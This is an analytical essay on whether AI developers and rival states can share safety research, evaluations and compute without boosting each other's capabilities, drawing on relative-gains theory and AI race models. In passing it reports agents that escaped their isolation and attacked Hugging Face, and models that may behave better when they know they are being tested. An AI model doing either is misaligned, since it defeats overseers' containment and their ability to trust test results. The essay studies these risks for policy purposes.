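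Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations as riskier to cooperate on than verification or protocols, yet governments already cooperate on them. The British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, though the two countries are allies. One worry is that evaluators develop techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, which a rival could use to improve its own. Telling models to think step by step, for example, greatly improved their answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may also draw on secret knowledge, and could show a hostile government how close its own model is to being able to help.

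Many evaluations can be run without a developer's secrets. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four published safety tests on up to 22 models from nine organizations, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. Some of the tests check whether an AI agent will carry out a harmful task or obey malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. The five independent researchers needed only the tests' official code and online access to the models.

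METR's investigation of OpenAI's July incident was very different, because the investigators worked inside the company. OpenAI would find it much harder to give a competitor or a Chinese laboratory that access. A single rating for evaluations therefore covers everything from tests that rivals can share freely to investigations that may need a neutral outsider. Bucknall and colleagues partly allow for this by suggesting that rivals work together on tests for false or biased content, which reveal less than tests of hacking skill. But the least sensitive tests often deal with less catastrophic dangers.

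### How much safety and capability overlap

If safety research were mostly capability research under another name, rivals could share very little of it without helping one another compete. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the overlap between the two in *Safetywashing*, whose title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

Ren and colleagues combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model. They weighted the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and the score captured about 71% of it. They then checked whether more capable models also ranked higher on safety tests. A correlation of 100% means the capability and safety rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tended to be less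 safe. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues counted anything under 40% as low.

| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognizing right and wrong in everyday situations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people would prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
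| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that people write to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Avoiding sycophancy, the habit of repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety tests were closely tied to capability. The high figure for MT-Bench fits the example of human feedback, because people tend to prefer answers from a more capable model. The link for biological weapons holds almost by definition, since a model that knows more biology will usually know more dangerous biology.

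The result can also depend on how researchers score a test. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score adds the gap between confidence and accuracy to a term that shrinks as a model gets more questions right. A more accurate model can therefore get a better (lower) Brier score without being better calibrated.

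This is only indirect evidence about sharing. Ren and colleagues measured whether more capable models do better on safety tests, but a developer needs to know whether its safety technique would make a rival's model more capable. For example, a technique for resisting jailbreaks could teach a rival something useful about training, even though more capable models were somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks. A direct test would apply the technique to one model and compare its capability before and after. The test would still miss anything the rival learned from the technique and used elsewhere.

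Newer studies of how models behave have found little overlap between safety and general quality. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are toward dangerous behavior, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between the two. It measured quality by the LMArena leaderboard, where users vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had counted an earlier version of that leaderboard as an alignment test, so researchers disagree about whether it measures general quality or alignment.

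*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how well models apply abstract human rights to people's lives. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its average safety score was 0.09 points lower. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was the most capable model in the study, but it was barely safer than Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 1.06 points lower on capability.

If these results hold more widely, a rival will not become safe just by catching up, and much safety work is separate from capability. But safety tests are not yet reliable enough to measure the overlap between safety and capability precisely. In one test that Wang and colleagues ran, a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and judges whether they are unsafe. Models' headline scores correlated with general knowledge at 0.76, but the share of harmless records they correctly recognized correlated with it at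 only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the headline score. Small samples were also misleading. Among seven models, those better at recognizing harmless records seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, but this pattern disappeared when Wang and colleagues looked at 18 models.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found similar problems in a larger study of 56 tests and 53 models. Tests meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models differently. Results on one version of BBQ, a test for social bias, correlated more closely with results on reasoning tests than with results on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had warned in 2024 that developers were using a version of BBQ that mostly measured capability. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only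 bias result developers report when they release a commercial model. Rivals that exchange such scores may learn more about the capability of each other's models than about their safety.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem in the Cold War. It wanted to stop Soviet nuclear weapons from going off by accident or without permission, but did not want to help the Soviet Union build better ones. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied the transfer of nuclear safety and security technologies in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024).

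The best-known example is the permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. The United States shared basic designs for it with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Drawing on Ding's work, Bucknall and colleagues argue that this was possible because both countries could see the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons. By the same reasoning, a more advanced device would be harder to share if explaining it meant revealing how the warhead worked.

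RAND also concludes from the case that contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. Such contact can be hard to maintain. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security center outside Beijing ten years ago, but rivalry has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats. NTI is trying to keep experts from the two countries talking.

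Developers can explain some AI safety measures separately from the systems they protect, as was true of the early permissive action links. OpenAI could tell a rival how its agents got around their isolation in July without explaining how it trained them. The motive for sharing is also similar, because a state can suffer from a rival's accident.

The analogy to nuclear weapon locks is weaker for safety techniques that change the model itself. Training on human feedback makes a model more useful, whereas adding a lock to a bomb does not make it more powerful. The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons, so a better lock did little to change the balance of power. In AI, where the leading American and Chinese models may be only months apart, even a modest improvement could affect that balance.

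Governments could also keep their warheads out of sight, while AI companies sell access to their models around the world. Another developer can copy some of a model's skills by asking it questions.

### Copying a model by questioning it

In distillation, developers use a stronger model's answers to train another model, often a smaller and cheaper one. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that in January 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and in February 2026 Anthropic made the same accusation against three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek.

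In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a much broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of using millions of requests to extract billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement," and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

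The agencies acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate technique but complained that the companies had broken American developers' terms of use and hidden where their requests came from. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes a gray market of intermediaries called "transfer stations," and pools of premium accounts that spread out the requests. The agencies also challenged DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, saying it left out the true cost of the data DeepSeek had obtained through distillation.

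China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. The ministry also claimed that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models," according to ITPro. In private talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

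People also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several reasons.

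The available evidence fits the more modest view better. Reuters notes that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model, but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced computing power. Chinese models still trail after about two years of the alleged copying. But they might be further behind without it, and the American agencies say it has made development much faster and cheaper. Settling the matter would require comparing models trained with and without American models' answers, because the number of tokens taken is not enough to settle it.

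The dispute points to a risk in any plan to give rivals access to a model, including as a reward for joining an agreement. But the alleged copying took place through ordinary commercial services, so refusing to cooperate on safety would not have prevented it. Safety testing can also require far less access than the alleged copying did. The four tests that Wang and colleagues used have only about 1,000 items per model, although some items take several requests, while the companies accused of distillation allegedly made millions of requests. A developer could therefore give a rival's safety team enough access to run such tests while limiting how much the rival could copy.

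Safety testing is harder to separate from helping a rival when testers need to see a model's reasoning. A written record of how a model reached its answer can help investigators understand why it misbehaved, but the Chinese companies allegedly sought such records to train their own models.

Defenses against copying can also interfere with safety research. According to Help Net Security, the American agencies advise developers to limit the depth of reasoning they show suspected copiers or secretly switch them to a weaker model. If a developer mistook an outside safety tester for a copier, the tester might unknowingly publish results for the wrong model. Registering testers in advance would reduce this risk, but the developer would then know when someone was testing its model and could make it behave better for the test.

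## Does concern for relative position rule out cooperation?

Even safety work that reveals no secrets can help one side more than the other. A government that worries about its relative position might therefore reject such work, even though it would make the country safer. International relations scholars argued for years about how often states behave this way, focusing mostly on trade and weapons.

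### The realist argument

Realists see international politics as a struggle for security among states that no higher authority can protect. Kenneth Waltz set out the modern version of the theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that because each state has to look after its own survival, it must ask who would gain more from a deal, not just whether both sides would benefit. The other state might use a larger gain to threaten or attack it.

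Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, used this idea against the liberal institutionalists, who thought international institutions could help states cooperate even without a world government. Institutions can help states catch and punish cheats, but a state may refuse a deal that it fully expects its partner to honor, because the deal can still leave the partner stronger. Grieco expected states to worry less about an ally's gains than about an adversary's, and more about industrial gains that could also strengthen an army.

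Grieco wrote the argument as a formula for what a deal is worth to a state:

U = V − k(W − V)

A state may care about the gap between its own gain and its rival's, and k is how much it cares. If k is 0, only its own gain matters. If k is 1, falling one unit behind its rival is as bad as losing one unit of its own gain. As k grows, the situation gets closer to a zero-sum contest.

Suppose state A gains 6 from a safety deal and its rival B gains 10. If k is the weight A puts on the gap of 4, A values the deal at 6 − 4k and refuses it when k exceeds 1.5. If B pays A 1 to join, A gains 7 and B gains 9. A then values the deal at 7 − 2k and refuses it only when k exceeds 3.5. The payment narrows the gap by 2 because it raises A's gain and lowers B's. If a third country paid the 1 instead, B would still gain 10, and the limit on k would rise only to about 2.3.

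If B paid 2, in money or in access to its technology, each state would have 8, and neither would have reason to refuse, whatever the value of k. This is why Fearon speaks of a relative-gains problem only when no division of the benefits would satisfy both states. If some division would, the states are merely bargaining hard.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pointed out that the formula is milder than Grieco's description of it. Grieco wrote that a state will decline or limit cooperation if it believes its partners are gaining relatively more. But under the formula, if k is 0.7, a state that gains 25 while its partner gains 60 should still accept the deal, because it is worth 0.5 to that state.

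Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what would happen without a deal. A state may resent an ally that gains far more from their alliance, and still join if it would otherwise be destroyed by a common enemy. This matters for AI because a safety deal may only stop things from getting worse. Suppose A and B are each at 10 today, both would fall to 2 without a deal, and a deal would put A at 8 and B at 14. Compared with no deal, A gains 6 and B gains 12, so A should accept as long as k is below 1. If the deal is compared with today instead, A loses 2 and B gains 4, and A seems to have every reason to refuse.

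### Patience and trust

Concern for the gap also makes cheating more tempting. The table applies Grieco's formula to A's payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | Value to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheats, B cooperates | 4 | 1 | 4 + 3k |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both cheat | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A cooperates, B cheats | 1 | 4 | 1 − 3k |

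If the two states play this game over and over, each can threaten to stop cooperating for good once the other cheats. Cheating then brings A an extra 1 + 3k in the first round and costs it 1 in every later round. Whether the threat is enough depends on A's discount factor, d, which is how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. A loss of 1 in every later round is worth d/(1 − d) today. Setting this equal to 1 + 3k gives the lowest discount factor at which A will keep cooperating:

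(1 + 3k) / (2 + 3k)

If a state doesn't care about the gap, the patience threshold for cooperation is 1/2. The threshold rises to 4/5 at k = 1 and approaches 1 as k grows, so when k is large, only an almost perfectly patient state would cooperate.

Cooperation in a stag hunt can break down at a much lower k. Suppose each state gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat, while a state that cheats alone gets 3 and leaves its partner with 0. Without concern for the gap, neither state wants to cheat on a partner that cooperates. With that concern, cheating alone is worth 3 + 3k, which is more than 4 once k exceeds 1/3. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and a state does better by cheating even if it trusts its partner to cooperate. Repeated play can still sustain cooperation, and at k = 1 it requires a discount factor of only 1/2, compared with 4/5 in the first game.

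Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion in general terms. Concerns about relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states and are a good reason to think of world politics as a prisoner's dilemma. But they matter much less if the states' absolute gains did not already form a prisoner's dilemma.

These results depend on the assumption in Grieco's formula that a state enjoys being ahead as much as it dislikes being behind. Yet Grieco also called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they mainly want to stop others from getting ahead of them. Economists use the term relative deprivation for the dislike of being behind without a matching enjoyment of being ahead. Stark and Kosiorowski (2026) model cooperation among people with this dislike in *Cooperation under comparison*.

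If states dislike being behind but take no pleasure in being ahead, cheating while the other state cooperates has a payoff of 4 in the prisoner's dilemma whatever k is, and the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation stays at 1/2. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium at any k, but it requires more trust as k rises, because cooperating with a state that cheats hurts more. A should cooperate if it thinks B is at least 67% likely to do so at k = 0, and at least 83% likely at k = 1. A purely defensive state is therefore a much better partner than the formula implies, if it can convince others that it is defensive.

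### A danger that both sides share

If a safety measure helps both sides equally, the gap between them does not change. Suppose a joint program lowers the risk of an accident by an amount worth 5 to each state. W − V is zero, so the program is worth 5 to each however large k is. Even a state that cared only about the gap would have no reason to refuse the program, though it would also have no reason to pay for it unless its rival paid just as much.

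The American decision to share basic designs for nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union fits this reasoning.

The leader can still lose an advantage when risk falls equally for both states. If customers and allied governments choose A's models because B's are unsafe, A loses some of those customers and allies when B's models become safer. Suppose shared work makes each state safer by 5 but also moves business or influence worth 3 from A to B. A then gains 2 and B gains 8, and A refuses once k exceeds 1/3. A method for controlling AI could also make a rival's weapons more usable, because an army cannot rely on a weapon that it cannot control.

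Better safety may also lead a rival to move faster or take more risk, which economists call risk compensation. If only fear of an accident kept B from building a more powerful system, B would go ahead once the danger was gone. Suppose better safety benefits each side by 5, but B's extra speed then benefits B by another 4 and harms A by 4. A ends up with 1 and B with 9, so A would refuse if k were more than 1/8. How much rivals would really speed up is a question for models of AI races, but even a state with little concern for its relative position could object if it expected a response this large.

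### More than two states

With more states involved, falling behind one partner matters less, because a state can gain on all the others at the same time. Suppose two more states, C and D, are present but get nothing from the earlier deal worth 6 to A and 10 to B. A gains 6, while the other three states gain an average of 3.3. If A compares itself with that average, it should accept the deal regardless of the value of k. Refusing could worsen A's position if B then made the deal with C.

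Snidal concluded that concerns about relative position weaken with more than two competitors, and that they cannot support the general realist case against cooperation. They might still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states matter far more than the rest.

Safety benefits dilute the gap less than most other benefits do, because they also reach outsiders. If C and D each gained 6 from the deal without joining it, A's competitors would gain 7.3 on average. A would again gain less than that average, but it would refuse the deal only if k exceeded 4.5, compared with 1.5 when B was its only rival.

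Grieco had agreed in 1988 that more partners could help, because they make a lopsided result less likely. But in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), a debate among Grieco, Powell and Snidal, Grieco argued that the assumptions in Snidal's model let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal replied with another proof, meant to show that his result about the number of states did not depend on those assumptions. Mosher later argued, in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (2003), that the result relied on two unstated and inaccurate assumptions.

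The averaging in the example above is one way such a result can mislead, because it treats A's gain relative to C as full compensation for its loss relative to B. If B could invade A and C could not, A would care much more about the loss than the gain.

### When today's gain can become tomorrow's threat

Grieco had built concern for relative gains into what states want. In Robert Powell's 1991 model, states want only absolute gains, but one state may later use an advantage to attack the other. If the losses from fighting would be small enough to make war a real option, states have to worry about gaps in their gains, and unequal deals become hard to sustain. The same states can cooperate if the losses would be too great for any of them to consider war.

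In the first deal, for example, B gains a lead of 4 over A. Suppose each point of that lead raises by 5 percentage points the chance that B can later force A to give up something worth 40. A's expected loss is then 4 × 5% × 40, or 8, which is more than the 6 it gains, so A refuses even though it doesn't care about the gap for its own sake. It acts as if k were 2. If B could never profit from using force, A would act as if k were 0.

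In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, Miller (2024) thinks this makes much of the old debate pointless. Drawing on Powell's later work, Miller argues that scholars confused cause and effect. How much a state cares about relative gains (k) depends on how secure it is, so theorists should explain k rather than assume it. Miller also takes up R. Harrison Wagner's argument that any good worth fighting over can be divided, so one state's larger share is always another's smaller one. This is true of territory but not of accident risk, which can fall for everyone at once.

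Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other important reasons for states to care about gaps. For example, a state might fear becoming dependent on a rival's technology even if there were no risk of war.

In Fearon's version of the problem, A could safely accept the unequal deal if B could bind itself never to exploit its lead, but no court can hold B to such a promise. Fearon therefore required evidence that at least one government feared the other would use its larger gain for military threats or economic extortion. Evidence that two states haggled over who would gain more was not enough.

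By this test, Fearon found the evidence from trade slim. Grieco studied talks between the United States and the European Community over non-tariff trade barriers, and Michael Mastanduno studied American responses to Japanese industrial policy. Both found hard bargaining for advantage. But military security did not seem to be at issue in Grieco's cases, and Mastanduno wrote that the immediate concern was economic well-being.

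Arms control is a harder test for those who expect cooperation, because the United States and the Soviet Union were the two leading powers and each could have destroyed the other. They still agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and in 1972 to limit missiles and missile defenses. According to Fearon, the main obstacles to the 1972 agreement were disputes about which missiles to count and what levels each side could have. Concern for relative position dominated the bargaining but did not prevent a deal. Both agreements were limited, though, and came after years of building enormous arsenals on both sides.

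### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

The United States and China lead in AI, so Snidal's argument that relative gains matter less when more states are involved offers little reassurance. For the United States, gaining on Britain or Canada would not make up for falling behind China. The two countries are adversaries, and AI has both civilian and military uses. Grieco expected states to worry most about gaps under these conditions. Lieshout argued that states are less sensitive to gaps when their capabilities are very different, but the United States and China are too close in AI for that to help much.

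Relative position already seems to matter to both governments and citizens. By limiting Chinese companies' access to computing power, the United States gives up some business to hold a rival back. The Open University, discussing the two countries, describes how a state may forgo gains in trade because it worries about its rival's position in security. Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022) ran parallel surveys in the United States and China, and attribute tensions over trade to citizens' growing concern about unequal gains. Their argument implies that people in the declining power are more critical of economic cooperation than people in the rising one. If the same holds for AI, a government that fears losing its lead may find even a fair safety agreement hard to defend at home.

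The most serious argument against cooperation is that the winner of the AI race could gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on everyone else. AI can help with AI research, so a lead of a few months might grow. A government with much better AI might then disable its rival's networks or weapons before the rival could respond. It could deliberately launch the kind of attack that OpenAI's agents accidentally made on Hugging Face.

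A decisive advantage would also weaken the threat that sustains repeated cooperation. Miller notes that a game in which one player can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because there may be no next round. When k is 1, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.8. Suppose A's is 0.9. If the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, A's effective discount factor is 0.81 and cooperation just survives. At 12%, it is 0.79 and cooperation fails. With no concern for the gap, cooperation could survive a chance of up to 44%. These figures are too optimistic because they omit the prize for winning, which would make cheating more attractive.

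So far, however, leads in AI have been short, and rivals have copied some of the leading models' skills. A sudden breakaway is still possible, but a state that expects one is relying on something that has not happened yet.

Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. China and the United States can both retaliate against an attack, so in Powell's terms the cost of war is very high. A state with better AI would have to neutralize its rival's nuclear forces or coerce that rival without risking retaliation. Superior software might help with either, but it would have to work the first time. Coercion short of war is the more plausible danger, and it may be enough to make governments cautious.

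Belief in a decisive advantage is also a stronger reason to withhold techniques that would strengthen a rival than to withhold work that reveals little, such as incident reporting. Even a state that expects the race to be decisive has reason to want methods of control that work, because it would not win if it lost control of its own AI. Whether it would share those methods with a rival depends on whether it fears the rival's accidents more than the rival's success.

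### Do companies care about rank itself?

A company does not have the problem Waltz described. The law protects it from violence, and if it fails, its owners lose their investment and its staff find other jobs. Economists usually assume that a company tries to maximize profit whether it has many competitors or none. Miller, following Powell, explains that a monopolist and a small competitor both seek profit but behave differently because they face different markets.

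A developer's profit can depend so much on its rank that wanting profit looks the same as wanting rank. Suppose a shared testing program would save developer A $6 million and developer B $10 million. B uses its extra savings to lower prices and takes customers worth $7 million from A. A would lose $1 million overall, so it refuses to take part even if it cares only about its own profit. Adding a separate concern about the gap between A and B would count some of the same loss twice. The two motives would lead to different choices if A and B sold to different customers. A company that wanted only profit would then accept the program, while one that cared enough about rank would still refuse.

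Fearon made a similar distinction for governments. A government may worry that its high-technology companies will lose money in industries where the largest producer has the lowest costs. That is a concern about absolute welfare, even though it depends on who is ahead. Much of the AI industry seems to have this cost structure, since training a model costs the same however many customers use it.

Developers' behavior so far looks more like concern for profit than hostility to any gain by a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic both support The Alignment Project, although competitors can use its published results without paying. A company with a very high k would not want to give competitors that benefit. But the contributions are small, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would do if sharing threatened its lead. OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a safety-conscious rival went much further, since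 it meant giving up first place, but it has not yet been tested.

Some people in these companies may want to be first for reasons other than profit. A founder may want the credit. Others may believe that a rival would handle powerful AI carelessly or use it to seize power, and this fear is closer to the one Waltz attributed to states. In the example above, a payment of slightly more than $1 million would persuade a company that cared only about profit to cooperate, but a company that feared what its rival would do with the lead would also want assurance about the rival's conduct.

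## Does shared safety research make a race safer or faster?

Shared research can make a given AI system less dangerous, but developers may respond by building more powerful systems or building them sooner. Researchers have studied this with mathematical models of races in which each competitor trades safety against speed. In most of these models, competition makes developers less careful, but the models differ on how much of the benefit of better safety research remains.

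### Why competitors cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest models of an AI race. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

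A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, because the AI works with probability s and the team then avoids losing e. Against this, the team already had one chance in n of winning, and its AI would now be more likely to fail by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal, so

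s = µ / (e × n),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and five teams choose 0.4.

Armstrong and colleagues list ways to reduce enmity, including building trust, merging projects, and sharing technologies or discoveries. Sharing could therefore lower the danger by making rivals less hostile, even if the findings were of little use.

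Findings that let teams take precautions with less loss of speed would also help. Armstrong and colleagues did not study this, but their formula is easy to extend. If research halves the speed that a team gives up for each unit of safety, the two teams in the first example raise their safety from 0.5 to 1 while giving up as much speed as before. In this version of the race, shared safety research makes both teams safer without making either faster. But the teams have only one kind of AI to build, so they cannot use safer methods to attempt something more dangerous.

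### Risk compensation

Real developers can choose between more and less powerful systems. In the invented example below, a developer can release a standard model or a powerful one, and would get nothing if a disaster occurred. Shared research then halves each model's risk of causing a disaster.

| | Standard model | Powerful model |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nothing goes wrong | 10 | 12 |
| Risk of disaster before the research | 2% | 20% |
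| Average value before | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| Risk of disaster after the research | 1% | 10% |
| Average value after | 9.9 | 10.8 |

The developer prefers the standard model, which has a 2% risk of disaster, until safety research cuts the powerful model's risk from 20% to 10%. It then switches to the powerful model, so the risk it takes rises from 2% to 10%, an effect called risk compensation. The research would have to remove more than 90% of the powerful model's risk to leave the world safer than before. But if the developer had cared so little about disaster that it was going to release the powerful model anyway, the same research would have halved the risk it took.

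Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* starts from a similar puzzle, in which a safety breakthrough reaches every relevant company and government, yet the AI systems deployed several years later are as risky as before. In a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors, this can happen because companies use the safety improvement to deploy riskier systems and outcompete their rivals. The improvement reliably lowers risk only when companies are already close to the highest performance they can practically reach. Safety research may therefore do the most good among careless companies, which have little room to become more reckless.

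Modeling Cooperation thinks a safety improvement is highly unlikely to increase total risk in practice. In Trager's model, an improvement increases total risk only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. More plausibly, competition would cancel some or all of the benefit.

In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found a wider range of conditions under which safety research can backfire. In their model, two states race to deploy a risky technology such as an AI weapon. Each can deploy at once or wait and learn more, and a state that knows enough can choose a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster that harms both states.

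In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If each deployment of the most powerful version a state can build has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states hold back. If the laggard then catches up, they deploy only a safer version. Between about 17% and 20%, they deploy the most powerful version if they are level. Below 17%, they deploy it at every stage. Research that lowers the risk from 21% to 16% therefore makes the race more dangerous, although research that lowers it far enough makes the race safer again. These figures describe the safest equilibrium in each case, so states that failed to coordinate could do worse.

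Stafford and colleagues concluded that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings with rivals until the findings can reduce the risk substantially. Researchers could instead concentrate on making a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it. In the two-model example, research that helped only the standard model would cut the risk from 2% to 1% without tempting the developer to switch.

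Waiting to share safety findings is a bad idea if rivals are already taking the risk, because they would keep taking it without the findings. Stafford and colleagues found that rivals are more likely to be taking it when enmity is high. AI developers seem to fall between rivals who already take the risk and rivals who hold back. Anthropic has made customers wait for a release, so it has some room to take more risk if its models become safer, while OpenAI failed to contain its own agents in July.

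### Leaders and laggards

Sharing can also change the gap between competitors, since some safety techniques improve capability. Stafford and colleagues found that whether a close race is the most dangerous kind depends on the competitor that is behind.

If the laggard badly wants to avoid losing and has a decent chance of winning with what it already has, it will deploy technology it does not yet understand. The leader may then take more risk too, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the danger falls. But a laggard that is far behind, or that does not much mind losing, prefers to wait. Helping it catch up would bring it into the race and increase the danger.

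China could be a capable laggard of the first kind, since it is an adversary of the United States and not far behind. If so, a technique that helped Chinese developers catch up might reduce the risk of an accident, even though the United States would lose part of its lead. Helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gave up could also reduce that risk. Stafford and colleagues warned against drawing such conclusions too generally, and suggested that reducing enmity, or dissuading both sides from deploying the technology, may be more effective than managing the gap between them.

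Rivals that cooperate on safety can also learn how close they are to each other in capability. Armstrong and colleagues found this knowledge dangerous, because a team that learns it is barely ahead has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ at 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster when neither team knows any capability, including its own. The chance rises to 33% when each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% when each knows both.

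Later work is less pessimistic. *Information Hazards in AI Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager) found that teams may also discover that they are far apart, and then compete less. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarizes the result as showing that public information about capability usually reduces risk, except in a highly hostile race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Developers that exchange test results therefore have more reason to leave out capability scores when they are closely matched and hostile than when one is clearly ahead.

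### Cheaper computing power

Sharing can take the form of computing power as well as findings. Jensen and colleagues asked whether developers become safer when computing power gets cheaper. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α / performance^θ

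Safety here means the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster. The constants A and B measure how productive each kind of spending is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as its performance rises.

If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer's odds of avoiding disaster are 9 to 1. If it uses four times as much computing power for each purpose, its odds improve to about 12.7 to 1 when θ is 0.5, stay the same when θ is 1, and worsen to about 6.4 to 1 when θ is 1.5. In general, cheaper computing power makes identical competitors safer when θ is less than α/β and more dangerous when θ is greater. Jensen and colleagues checked this by computer for many combinations of values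 because the model was too complex for a general proof.

Nobody knows which side of the line AI is on. Jensen and colleagues pointed to a 2022 study in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew. That result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about systems that can do AI research or attack computer networks. The condition also suggests that the most useful safety research to share would be techniques that lower θ by making safety easier to maintain in powerful systems. Such techniques can turn extra computing power from a danger into a benefit.

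The effects of giving cheap computing power to only one developer depend on the size of the subsidy. If it is large enough, rivals cannot compete, and the developer that receives it can be very safe. A small subsidy can increase the danger because the rival reduces its safety efforts to keep up, even when the recipient is somewhat more careful than the rival. OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a safety-conscious rival would avoid this problem, since OpenAI would drop out of the race. Jensen and colleagues add that even a very large subsidy may not work if the developer wants better performance for its own sake rather than to win.

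### What would make a developer wait another month?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to measure how much competition speeds up AI development. Gan models three developers during a "takeoff period," which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any developer, such as losing control of an AI system, destroys the future profits of all three.

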